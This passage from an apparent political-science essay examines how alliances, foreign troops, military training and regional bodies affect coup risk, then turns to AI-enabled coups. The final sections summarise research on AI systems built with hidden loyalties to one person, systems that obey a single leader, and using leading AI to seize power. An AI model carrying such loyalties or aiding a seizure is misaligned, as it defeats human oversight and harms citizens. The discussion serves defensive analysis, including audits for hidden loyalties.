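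A better test of Boix's theory would have let the effect of an alliance vary with the ally's wealth. If he is right, the estimated effect of a Cold War alliance should be harmful for poor allies and close to zero or positive for rich ones. His regressions let the effect of income vary with the international order, but do not estimate separate alliance effects for rich and poor countries.

Another of his measures scores countries' alliances according to the theory. A country gets 1 for an alliance with a democratic power in a democratic order, 0 for no alliance, −1 for an alliance with a democratic power in a polarised order and −2 for one with an authoritarian power in an antidemocratic order. After the Second World War, countries with higher scores had fewer breakdowns. But Norway in 1970 scores lower than neutral Sweden and the same as Turkey. The result may come largely from Soviet clients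 at the bottom of the scale and the new democracies of the 1990s at the top.

Boix measures the breakdown of democracy, which can include self-coups but excludes coups against dictators. Observations ten years apart can also miss a junta that takes power after one and leaves before the next. Boix notes that 45 of the 53 democracies of 1960 remained democratic three decades later, but he seems to compare only the two dates, and Greece and Chile both had long military dictatorships in between.

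### Sudden shifts in power

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that the sudden rise or fall of a great power produces a wave of similar regimes elsewhere. The winner can impose its system on defeated states and offer money and protection to those that adopt it, and others copy it because it appears to work. Democracy spread after 1918 and 1989 for these reasons, fascism gained admirers as Germany recovered in the 1930s, and both democracy and communism spread after 1945. Many of the new regimes then failed because the wave had brought reform to countries that could not sustain it.

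Gunitsky's argument adds to Boix by suggesting that the years just after a shift differ from the calmer years of the same order. The 1990s, therefore, may not be typical of American hegemony. But only a handful of such shifts occurred in the twentieth century, and most came with a world war or an economic collapse, which could have brought down governments on their own. Revolutions can also spread without such a shift, as they did across Europe in 1848. His theory better explains why many weak governments changed together than why Belgium's did not change.

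### American troops and coups

Allen, Campbell and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence that foreign forces prevent coups. In *US Military Deployments and the Risk of Coup d’État*, they analysed coups from 1951 to 2019 and found that American troops made a coup less likely. They argue that deployments support the government and its security forces, and reduce what plotters can gain from a successful coup. In the colonels' calculation described earlier, troops would therefore lower both the chance of success and the value of power.

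The American jets over Manila in 1989 show how this can happen. Officers still seized power in Greece in 1967, South Korea in 1979 and 1980, and Turkey in 1980 while American forces were stationed there. An average effect allows for exceptions, but these matter more than most because they involved allies whose bases Washington particularly wanted to keep.

Selection bias is a serious problem in studies of foreign troops and coups. West Germany and Japan hosted some of the largest American garrisons for decades, but neither was likely to have a coup in the 1960s or 1970s even without them. A statistical model can allow for these countries' wealth, but it will still overestimate the troops' effect if it omits something else that made them safe, such as the discrediting of their old armies in 1945. The United States may also prefer to build expensive bases where it expects the government to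 last.

A country that loses its foreign garrison keeps most of its other traits, so departures help test whether the troops prevented coups. France told American forces to leave in 1966 and had no coup attempt afterwards. The Philippines had several coup attempts in the late 1980s, while the American bases were open, and fewer after the last base closed in 1992. Two cases cannot overturn a result based on seven decades of data, and both countries had other reasons to become more stable. French officers, for example, had lost their cause when Algeria became independent. But neither country had the increase in coup attempts that we would expect if the troops had been the main thing holding officers back.

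### American training and coups

Military training by the United States, by contrast, seems to make coup attempts more likely. Savage and Caverley argue in *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (2017) that training increases an army's power relative to its government. Their summary in War on the Rocks, *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017), reports that between 1971 and 2009, 5.3 per cent of countries that had received training under the main American programme, International Military Education and Training (IMET), had a military-backed coup attempt in the following year, compared with 2.7 per cent of countries that had not.

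Savage and Caverley also found that 60 per cent of these coup attempts took place in countries with recent training, but their other figures imply that about 43 per cent of all country-years followed training. Rich countries usually pay for their officers' courses themselves, which puts many countries at low risk of coups in the untrained group and could explain part of the gap. When Savage and Caverley allowed for other differences between countries, training still roughly doubled the odds of a coup attempt. The effect appeared both during and after the Cold War, and was smaller but still detectable in democracies.

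In *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, Savage estimates that training raises the risk of a coup attempt in an average case from about 1 to 2 per cent a year. Even if he is right, a trained army will not attempt a coup in most years. Over twenty years, however, those rates would give a country a 33 per cent chance of at least one attempt with training, compared with 18 per cent without it.

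The IMET programme explicitly teaches respect for civilian control and human rights, but Savage and Caverley think its students more readily learn that soldiers belong to a profession with standards and loyalties separate from the government's. An officer who returns to a corrupt ministry may feel entitled to correct it. Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian lieutenant colonel, took a master's degree at the US National Defense University and later helped lead a failed attempt to overthrow the dictator Yahya Jammeh. His six-page plan was full of Pentagon terms such as "centers of gravity".

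Savage and Caverley have a reasonable answer to the suspicion that US training is linked to coups only because Washington trains coup-prone armies. A recent coup is the best predictor of another, but American policy is to reduce training after a coup. Some of the most dangerous years therefore fall in the untrained group, which should make training look safer than it is. The recipient governments also choose most of the students, so American selection of promising officers is unlikely to explain the result. It remains possible that Washington offers more places to countries where it already sees signs of trouble.

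A later study gives a reason to doubt that training in general is to blame. Theodore McLauchlin, Lee Seymour and Simon Pierre Boulanger-Martel collected data on 34 American programmes that taught more than 2.3 million people between 1999 and 2016. According to Inkstick Media's *Undemocratic shifts in state control* (2022), they again found a link between IMET and coup attempts but none for the other programmes. The American regional security centres showed no link either, though they also teach senior officers, the group best placed to lead a coup.

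If military skill and useful contacts were enough to make coups more likely, other courses should have had the same effect. Either IMET affects its students differently or it attracts a different kind of student. However, the newer data cover only 18 years, when coups were less common than in the 1970s, so they could miss a modest effect of the other programmes.

The subject of military training may matter more than who pays for it. *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* (Scharpf and Savage 2025) uses records of 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the United States trained Latin American soldiers. After the Cuban Revolution, the school taught many of them to fight insurgents at home. These counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while training in conventional warfare strengthened civilian control. Scharpf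 and Savage look at influence as well as coups because an army that can dictate policy has less need to seize power.

NATO mainly prepared its members' armies for a conventional war against the Soviet Union, which gave them little reason to study domestic politics. This helps reconcile the American evidence with the record of most NATO members. Greece is also consistent with this explanation, since its officers had fought communists in a civil war and still planned for an internal emergency. But the evidence from Latin American courses is only indirect for Europe, and it cannot establish that NATO's training kept Danish or Dutch officers loyal.

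### Does NATO enlargement spread democracy?

Supporters of NATO's expansion after the Cold War promised that it would spread democracy. *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy* (Reiter 2001) found no correlation between NATO membership and the spread of democracy during or after the Cold War. Reiter also thought that enlargement would worsen relations with Russia for little benefit. The political scientists Harvey Waterman and Dessie Zagorcheva debated him in *Correspondence* (2001), an exchange of letters in the same journal.

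The order of events helps explain Reiter's finding. Portugal, Greece and Turkey were all dictatorships for part of their time in NATO. Spain became a democracy before it joined, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had held several free elections before they entered in 1999. But the lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that NATO had no effect. If membership made new democracies somewhat safer, that would be unlikely to show up in data on a few countries over a few years.

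Zoltan Barany took the opposite view in *Europe Moves Eastward* (2004), calling NATO an essential instrument of democratic transition in Eastern Europe. He argues that it provided the security that democracy needs, had a good influence on politics generally and helped shape specific defence policies. *Why NATO Enlargement Was a Good Idea* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2016) says that NATO moved authority over the army from presidents and prime ministers to defence ministries and parliaments, and trained soldiers and civilians to accept wider supervision. The article argues that the alliance's guarantee weakened nationalist politics, though it concedes that this was not enough in Poland and Hungary.

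Reiter and his critics are partly answering different questions. NATO might have done little to make countries hold free elections but still made it harder for generals to act without civilian permission. The second effect is the one that matters for coups, but democracy indexes barely measure it. It is also hard to test in Eastern Europe, because the region's armies had given their governments little trouble before NATO expanded there.

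Other critics thought the EU was a more important influence than NATO. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020), in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*, note that sceptics made this argument in the 1990s and that the debate has changed little since. Pevehouse found that democracies last longer after joining mostly democratic organisations, but this doesn't show which of the two mattered more, because both are mostly democratic.

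The effects of NATO and EU membership are hard to separate statistically because several countries joined both at around the same time. The Baltic states, Slovakia and Slovenia joined the EU within about five weeks of joining NATO in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania joined it less than three years after NATO. Researchers can learn more from countries that joined only one. Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia are in NATO but not the EU, while Austria, Ireland, Malta and Cyprus are in the EU but not NATO. None of these seven countries has had a successful coup since joining, so researchers can't compare the two groups by coup rate. Comparing their courts or parliamentary control of the army might be more revealing, but researchers would have to account for differences such as Albania starting out much poorer than Austria.

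Formal alliances are also only part of modern military cooperation. Kinne (2018), in *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network*, examines how defence cooperation agreements spread. A country can have several of these agreements but no formal ally, so it will look isolated in a study that counts only promises of mutual defence. Governments choose these partners too, so a simple comparison of signatories with other countries would have the same selection effect as a comparison of NATO members with non-members.

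### Too few coups in rich democracies

The evidence is most consistent on the importance of wealth and of what outsiders do. Boix finds that richer democracies were less likely to break down, and that extra income still made them slightly safer above $10,000 a head in 1996 prices. American troops were associated with fewer coups and the main American training programme with more, so outside support does not have a single effect. This is consistent with Boutton's finding that dictators purge their armies more readily when they expect an ally's help.

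These results come mostly from countries where coups happen. Savage and Caverley's estimate depends on countries such as Mali, because the effect of training cannot be measured in a country that had no coups either with or without it. Applying the result to a rich democracy assumes that training would multiply the risk there by the same factor. Doubling the earlier illustrative risk of 0.07 per cent a year would add about one coup attempt every 1,400 years, an increase too small to detect.

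A protective effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose NATO membership halved a rich democracy's annual coup risk, from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 47,000 country-years each for members and non-members. Thirty countries would take more than 1,500 years to provide enough data for one group. Since 1949, there have been only about 1,300 country-years of democracy among NATO members other than Greece and Turkey, and about 600 among the eight comparable democracies outside the alliance.

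Researchers can look for signs of coup risk that are more common than coups, such as arrests for plotting, open threats by generals or purges of the officer corps. But these are also rare in countries like Denmark, and governments have reasons to hide plots or invent them. Researchers may therefore learn more about the richest democracies from archives and officers' own accounts than from another regression on coups.

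## Would outside powers still want to defend elected governments while competing over AI?

Foreign support can prevent a coup only if some government still wants to give it. If the United States and China led opposing blocs, Boix's theory predicts that Washington would support democracy in rich allies such as Japan and Germany but tolerate friendly autocrats in poorer or less stable countries.

This prediction assumes that American leaders prefer democracy abroad when supporting it requires little sacrifice, and that the two blocs have different kinds of government. Both were roughly true in the Cold War. If American leaders no longer had that preference, even rich allies could not count on their help against plotters.

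### What the Trump administration wants from its allies

In its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (December 2025), the Trump administration seeks good relations with other countries "without imposing on them democratic or other social change". It argues that earlier US governments tried to dominate the world, a burden Americans would not bear, and that other countries' affairs matter only when they directly threaten American interests. It promises to stop "hectoring" the Gulf monarchies about their form of government. Boix would expect this tolerance, although the administration justifies it by respect for sovereignty, not by fear of losing the Gulf to China.

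In Europe, by contrast, the administration does want to change how allies govern. It accuses many European governments of suppressing their opponents, welcomes the growing influence of "patriotic European parties" and plans to cultivate resistance to Europe's current course. Vice-President JD Vance made a similar complaint in Munich in February 2025, citing Romania, whose constitutional court had annulled a presidential election over suspected Russian interference. His complaint had some merit, because annulling an election is a drastic step and the Romanian authorities had published little evidence.

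The administration still says it wants "capable, confident, democratic allies", but it disagrees with European governments about who is threatening democracy, and plotters could exploit that. The Greek officers of 1967 and the Turkish officers of 1980 could expect leniency because they were anti-communists. Officers in Europe today might claim to be rescuing free speech or national sovereignty. The strategy does not endorse illegal seizures of power, and the parties it praises compete in elections. But plotters would have more reason than before to hope for a mild American reaction.

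The rivalry with China may also be less ideological than Boix's theory assumes. Chatham House's *Trump’s new national security strategy* (2025) finds that the administration criticizes Europe most harshly and treats China only as an economic competitor. This slightly overstates the case, since the strategy also plans to deter a war over Taiwan. Still, competition over markets and technology gives Washington less reason to prefer democratic governments than a contest between political systems did.

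### Election statements and democracy aid

In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats not to comment on the fairness of foreign elections unless there was a "clear and compelling" interest in doing so, according to Reuters' *Trump administration tells US diplomats abroad not to opine on foreign elections* (2025). The Associated Press reports that the instructions were to normally congratulate the winner and, where appropriate, mention shared interests. According to The Dispatch, Rubio's cable cited a speech in Saudi Arabia in which Trump had criticised "interventionalists" for lecturing Gulf states on how to govern themselves.

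Prompt congratulations can help an elected winner, but Brazil's electoral authorities also wanted American statements of support before the 2022 vote. Under Rubio's instructions, diplomats would need to show a compelling interest before vouching for an election.

The administration also cut most foreign aid, including money for election monitors, independent media and civic groups. In March 2025 Rubio said the administration was cancelling 83 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency, because they did not serve, or even harmed, American interests. The administration also withheld money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports democratic groups abroad, until a court ordered its release. Congress then continued the Endowment's funding for 2026.

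These cuts hardly affect the risk of a coup in Belgium or Japan, which did not depend on such aid. Even in poorer democracies they may have little immediate effect, since Poast and Urpelainen found no sign that routine work by international organisations prevented breakdowns. The cuts may matter more in a disputed election, when foreign governments need credible local observers to tell them who won.

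### Tariffs and sanctions over Bolsonaro's trial

Brazil is the clearest case of the United States pressing a country not to punish alleged coup plotters. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods and called the trial of Jair Bolsonaro a witch hunt. Prosecutors accused Bolsonaro of plotting to stay in power after losing the 2022 election, which would have been a self-coup. Trump also complained about Brazilian court orders against American social-media companies and about unfair trade, although the United States sold more to Brazil than it bought. Later that month the Treasury imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the judge in charge of the case, under a law aimed at human rights abusers.

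The pressure failed, and in September the court convicted Bolsonaro and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. In November, when food prices had become a political problem in the United States, Trump exempted Brazilian coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Moraes in December. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them.

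Future plotters may still have noticed the attempt. The colonels in the earlier example would lose 60 if their coup failed, and they gave up because they expected allied sanctions worth 50 if it succeeded. If they think a foreign friend will get their prison sentences reduced, so that they lose only 40 if they fail, their expected gain rises from −5 to 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 5, and the coup is worth attempting again. Bolsonaro's imprisonment should make plotters doubt that such a friend can help, at least in a country with independent courts.

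Boix's theory does not explain this episode well. Putting a former president on trial was not about to move Brazil into a Chinese bloc, and the tariffs gave it a reason to trade more with China. Trump's sympathy for a political ally explains the episode better. He also endorsed Viktor Orbán, who lost Hungary's election in April 2026. If American policy depends on such sympathies, it could change again after the 2028 presidential election. But officers in allied countries would know that, and might expect any penalty for a coup to last only until the next change of president.

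### The commitment to NATO in late 2026

The United States remains committed to NATO on paper. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued in July, the allies reaffirmed Article 5 and called themselves an alliance of "free and democratic nations". ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, reports that Trump later dodged a direct question about the commitment. In *NATO 3.0*, Taussig (2026) describes a crisis of confidence among the allies, caused partly by Trump's occasional threats to leave.

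Trump also threatened to seize Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a democratic member of the alliance. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that this would end NATO. After the Ankara summit he threatened to withdraw troops from Europe if he did not get a deal, according to Hallas (2026), in *Trump threatens troop withdrawals if deal on Greenland isn't struck*. In September he signed an agreement that allows more American bases. The Governments of Denmark, Greenland and the United States' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* expressly reaffirms Danish sovereignty over the island. Amiri and Keaten (2026), in *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions*, report that Trump would not answer when asked whether he had ruled out acquiring it.

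Troop cuts now look smaller than the allies had feared. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) described plans in September to remove up to half of the roughly 80,000 American troops there. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that by mid-November the allies expected to lose about 5,000, though the decision was still Trump's. That would leave about 75,000. Congress had barred cuts below 76,000 unless the Pentagon consulted allies and assessed the risks, but Großwald notes that this rule applied only to funds for the fiscal year that ended in September.

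The Straits Times reports that the cut was smaller because the Pentagon was pleased with higher European defence spending and had realised how much it needed European bases for the war with Iran. Those reasons make the alliance more durable, but they would apply equally to an ally under military rule. Henry Kissinger made much the same argument for arming the Greek junta in 1969.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants NATO to recover the discipline of the Cold War, when members had strong national defences and contributed their share. Greece and Turkey remained members during that period even under military governments. The United States may therefore keep defending its allies' territory without doing much to protect their elected governments from military coups.

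### What Europe could do without American help

European governments could replace part of the lost deterrent. About three-fifths of EU countries' goods exports go to other EU countries, and only about 8 per cent go to the United States. So officers who seized power in a member state would have much more to fear from the economic reaction of their neighbours than from that of the United States.

Suppose the penalty of 50 facing the colonels consists of 30 from the EU and 20 from the United States. If they see a 90 per cent chance that the EU will act and an 80 per cent chance that the Americans will, they expect a penalty of 27 + 16 = 43, just above the 40 needed to deter them. If the chance of American action falls to 20 per cent, they expect only 31, and the coup becomes worth attempting. The EU could restore deterrence by raising its penalty from 30 to 40.

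So far, the EU has mainly prepared for dangers other than coups. The European Democracy Shield, which the Commission presented in November 2025, covers foreign disinformation, election security, independent media and civic groups. The Commission has also proposed tying more of the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget to respect for the rule of law, which could make backsliding more expensive. Neither measure sets out what other member governments would do if soldiers or a prime minister seized power.

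The EU still gets faster results from candidates that want to join. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament passed a law that put two anti-corruption agencies under political control. Thousands of Ukrainians protested in wartime, and European leaders warned that the law would damage the country's bid for membership. Parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days after passing the law. Because the protesters and the EU wanted the same thing, nobody can say how much each contributed to the reversal.

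EU pressure did not restrain the government of Georgia, a candidate country, after it lost interest in joining. The ruling party said in November 2024 that it would not pursue membership talks until the end of 2028, and police then cracked down on protesters. The EU ended visa-free travel for Georgian diplomats and officials, but Orbán's Hungary blocked sanctions on the people responsible for the crackdown. The government stayed in power and kept arresting its opponents.

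The United States has opposed some of Europe's efforts against disinformation. In December 2025 it banned Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four anti-disinformation campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of trying to make American platforms censor opinions. Plotters might try to exploit this dispute by presenting a coup as a defence of free speech against European regulators.

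### Nigeria's intervention in Benin

The most forceful recent defence of an elected government came from Benin's neighbours. On 7 December 2025, members of Benin's special forces seized the state broadcaster, tried to capture President Patrice Talon and announced that they had removed him. Talon's government asked Nigeria for help. Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* reports that Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, ordered air strikes on the plotters' positions and sent troops. The coup collapsed within hours.

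The regional bloc ECOWAS gave the intervention a legal basis. In its first statement that day, it offered to deploy its standby force (ECOWAS, 2025). It then ordered troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone into Benin under its 1999 security protocol, according to a second statement (ECOWAS, 2025). African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls this the first military intervention to stop a coup under that protocol. France supplied intelligence, according to International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025).

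Nigeria had its own reasons. Obasi mentions its security cooperation with Benin against jihadists, a recent trade agreement, and Tinubu's wish to recover from his failure to reverse the 2023 coup in Niger. Such self-interest may be more dependable than a distant power's commitment to democracy, because a neighbour has to live with the results of a coup.

Benin was also an easier case than Niger because its president was free to ask for help and loyal troops were still fighting. In Niger, the presidential guard was holding the president, so a rescue could have killed him. ECOWAS had also failed to stop or reverse coups in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Guinea-Bissau. After Benin, it promised stronger sanctions and "zero tolerance", according to JURIST's *ECOWAS declares state of emergency as coups threaten rule of law* (2025). But Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso had already left the bloc, so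 it can't threaten their juntas with loss of membership.

The intervention protected a president who was weakening democracy himself. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026), in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, note that Benin's electoral commission had disqualified the leading opposition candidate in October, and that parliament had lengthened presidential terms from five to seven years in November. The mutineers cited the exclusion of opposition candidates among their grievances. ECOWAS responded quickly to the soldiers who appeared on television but had no response to these earlier steps, much as the EU has struggled to deal with Hungary.

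Europe has no standing arrangement like the one ECOWAS used. The EU's solidarity clause commits members to help each other after terrorist attacks and disasters, but does not mention coups. A government facing a coup could still invite foreign troops, as Talon did, but its neighbours would have to decide within hours, without having prepared for such a mission.

### Data centres in the place of bases

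During the Cold War, the United States had a reason to overlook how its partners governed when they hosted its military bases. Advanced AI needs chips, electricity, data centre sites and access to the best models, and competition for these could have a similar effect. The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy and a lot of money to invest, and in its strategy the White House celebrates Trump's success in winning their support for American AI.

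In May 2025 Trump agreed to plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing capacity. In November his administration authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The licences required security measures and reporting, mainly to keep the technology from China, but not political reform. The administration argues that if American companies do not supply such countries, Chinese companies will.

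These deals show that autocracies can buy American AI chips, but not that AI made Washington more tolerant of autocracy. The United States has worked with Gulf monarchies for decades because of their oil and military bases. Joe Biden's administration, which spoke far more about democracy, also supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024. No elected government fell in the Gulf, so Washington did not have to choose between defending one and selling chips.

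A coup in an elected partner with valuable data centres, such as Malaysia, would be a better test. American law requires the government to stop most aid to a country after the military overthrows its elected leader, but presidents have found ways around it, as when Barack Obama's administration avoided deciding whether Egypt's military takeover in 2013 was a coup. The law also doesn't cover commercial chip sales, so American companies could keep doing business with a junta unless the president stopped them.

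At first, data centres may constrain Washington's response to a coup less than military bases did. The supplier can refuse to send more chips, whereas the Greek junta already controlled the territory that American ships and aircraft depended on. But once an American company runs much of its computing capacity in a host country, a break with that country would hurt its customers, and the company would have good reason to lobby Washington to recognise whoever had taken power.

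Chinese exports can weaken American conditions further. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial-recognition technology, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in American AI exports. This does not prove that the technology kept rulers in power, since governments that bought it because they expected unrest may have cracked down even without it. But it suggests that a junta would find a willing supplier in China if the United States refused to sell to it. Washington could therefore decide to sell for fear of losing the customer.

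### Why rivalry could also help democracies

Competition over AI could also make stable democratic allies more valuable. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. A coup in any of these rich democracies could disrupt the supply. Washington would also have to consider whether an unpopular junta might give China secrets in return for support.

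On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, in what amounted to an attempted self-coup. Yoon strongly supported the American alliance, and his opponents were friendlier to China. Washington therefore had a reason to tolerate him on grounds of alignment, but Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that Yoon had badly misjudged the situation, and the United States postponed defence talks.

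Campbell spoke only after parliament had voted down martial law and Yoon had backed down, about six hours after declaring it, so American pressure did not defeat him. But the outcome gave Washington no reason to regret its caution. Trump at first suggested that a "purge or revolution" was taking place under Yoon's elected successor, Lee Jae-myung, then accepted Lee's explanation when they met in August 2025. The two governments later agreed on large investments, and the alliance survived the change of president.

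Boix's theory fits South Korea better than Brazil, since South Korea is rich and both its main parties want to keep the American alliance. The other half of his prediction is harder to judge because supply networks increasingly include both democracies and autocracies. Pax Silica, an American-led group set up in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, began with partners such as Japan, South Korea and Britain, and soon admitted Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If Boix is right about such mixed alliances, Washington could cooperate closely with rich democracies without making democracy a condition of that cooperation.

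### The Manchester Compact

Britain is proposing an international agreement on AI that could, in principle, also discourage its use in coups. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham calls for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would have four guardrails: people should be able to direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI does good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

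The proposal does not mention coups, self-coups or any other seizure of power. Burnham says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but proposes nothing to stop an elected leader from using AI to stay in office illegally. An AI system that did exactly what a president ordered could meet the demand for human control and still help him arrest the opposition. Officials would also be unlikely to treat their own head of government as a bad actor.

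The independent checks could still be useful if experts tested whether a model has secret instructions to obey one person, or whether it would help an official carry out plainly unlawful orders. The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, so Britain could still add such tests.

Getting the G20 to agree would be harder, since its members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Their rulers might welcome a rule against using AI to overthrow governments, for the same reason that African leaders support regional bodies that promise to rescue them from coups. They would be much less interested in a rule that also stopped governments from using AI to make themselves impossible to remove.

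## Would outside pressure still deter a coup carried out with AI?

Most of the methods described so far for stopping a coup from abroad rely on influencing people, such as officers who fear for their careers, exporters who fear for their markets, or soldiers who are waiting to see which side wins. If AI systems took over much of these people's work, foreign governments would have fewer people to influence.

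### A coup with few accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest argument that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people who might refuse to cooperate with a coup. Without such AI, even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions Ghana, where soldiers who had taken power eventually gave it back because so much of society would not go along with them.

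Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. First, a president or general could openly deploy systems that obey one person. This might seem justified, because a president is often the lawful commander of the army and it is hard to specify when a machine should refuse an order. Second, the head of an AI company could secretly make systems loyal to himself, so that they appeared to serve the army that bought them until he called on them. Third, a few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at political strategy, hacking or weapons design, which would help them even if the army were still made up of humans.

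Not all of these would count as coups in the data discussed earlier. A president who used loyal machines to stay in office would be committing a self-coup, and a company's chief executive holds no position in the state. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) adds that AI systems can contribute to a coup but cannot turn an event into one just by coordinating with each other. These distinctions could affect the foreign response. For example, the American ban on aid after military coups might not apply if a president or chief executive seized power with machines.

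### How AI changes the plotters' calculation

In the colonels' calculation, AI would mainly change p, the chance of success. Davidson and colleagues accept that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In the earlier example, this kind of loyalty kept p at 5 per cent in a rich country, and sanctions hardly mattered there. If automation raised p, sanctions would matter more, but they would also have to be heavier. Setting the expected gain to zero gives the smallest penalty that deters a coup:

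S = V − C × (1 − p) / p

The table keeps the colonels' invented values of 100 for power and 60 for the cost of failure.

| Chance of success | Expected gain without sanctions | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −52 | None needed |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 70% | 52 | 74 |
| 90% | 84 | 93 |

The allies' penalty of 50 deters colonels with an even chance of success, but not those with a 70 per cent chance. To deter colonels with a 90 per cent chance, the allies would have to take away almost all the value of holding power. Rich democracies could therefore need outside protection more than ever at a time when it is less likely to work.

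Outsiders would also find it harder to lower p by warning wavering officers in the first hours of a coup. Davidson thinks a plotter might need only about a tenth of the military's AI systems if the others did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A statement from Washington or Brussels would not change the behaviour of systems that do nothing by default, though it could influence the people who can switch them off.

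Automation could reduce the penalty too. Suppose that 30 of the 50 comes from the trouble that unpaid officers, idle workers and ruined exporters would cause. If AI does their work and this part falls to 10, the total penalty falls to 30 and the coup is worth attempting again, with an expected gain of 5. Foreign courses and allied postings would also lose their influence, because the drones that replace officers have no careers to protect. But automation would protect a junta less well from shortages than from its citizens' anger about them, because automated factories would still need imported fuel, minerals and spare parts.

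The speed of a coup matters less for deterrence than the period after it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system could subvert any existing military or political authority. But conventional coups are already fast, and the Greek colonels took Athens in a night. A slow penalty can still deter people, as prison does, if they expect to suffer it eventually. It fails if the new rulers can make themselves independent of outsiders first. Suppose the penalty of 50 builds up at 10 a year for five years. If AI lets the junta replace what it has lost within two years, its total penalty is only 20, and the coup has an expected gain of 10.

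Hidden loyalties could also lower C, the cost of failure, because a plotter could prepare a coup and abandon it without being found out. If C fell from 60 to 30, the colonels would have an expected gain of 10 even with the full sanctions. Foreign governments can do little about this from a distance. Davidson and colleagues recommend keeping records of how people use powerful systems and having independent experts audit the systems for hidden loyalties. Both would make preparing a coup riskier.

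### Cutting off chips and models

Outsiders can also threaten to cut off AI services to a regime that relies on foreign providers. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI can make a state more capable while making its leader dependent on the companies that provide the AI. In the example above, automation reduced the penalty to 30. If the plotters also expected to lose AI services worth 20 to them, the penalty would return to 50 and they would not attempt the coup.

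A cut-off during the coup could do even more, because it would affect p as well as S. A supplier that withdrew its systems within hours, faster than trade sanctions can work, might make the coup not worth attempting even without later sanctions.

How quickly a cut-off works depends on what the supplier controls. A supplier can almost immediately stop a model that runs on its own computers, since every request has to reach those computers, but nobody can recall a model that a government has downloaded. A ban on selling chips takes much longer to have an effect, because the chips already in the country keep working. The American embargo on Greece had the same weakness, since the colonels kept the tanks they already had.

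The allies also have to be willing to carry out the threat. If hospitals and banks used the same services as the army, a complete cut-off could kill people the allies wanted to help, and plotters would expect the allies to hesitate. A supplier could close only the defence ministry's accounts, but then it would have to stop soldiers from using the health ministry's.

### The country with the best AI

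No other country can cut off the country that leads in AI, currently the United States, which has both the strongest models and most of the computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

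American allies have some leverage because they help make advanced chips, and they could stop supplying a government that had seized power in Washington. But the new rulers would keep the data centres they already had, and the allies would be confronting the country that defends them. The allies might do more by refusing to recognise the new rulers and by supporting the American courts, state governments and companies that resisted.

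The United States has never had an outside protector, so its freedom from successful coups is the best example of the domestic explanation. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes American soldiers as strongly opposed to breaking the law and loyal to the Constitution. He also thinks it might be legal now to build military robots that simply follow the president's orders. If such robots replaced enough soldiers, the country would lose part of its domestic protection and have no outside protector to make up for it.

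Davidson and colleagues think that a successful coup in the country leading in AI could eventually let the coup's leaders effectively control the rest of the world. Those leaders might stop other countries from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that changed the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or make their economy grow much faster than everyone else's. In *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing their report, the researchers suggest that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first.

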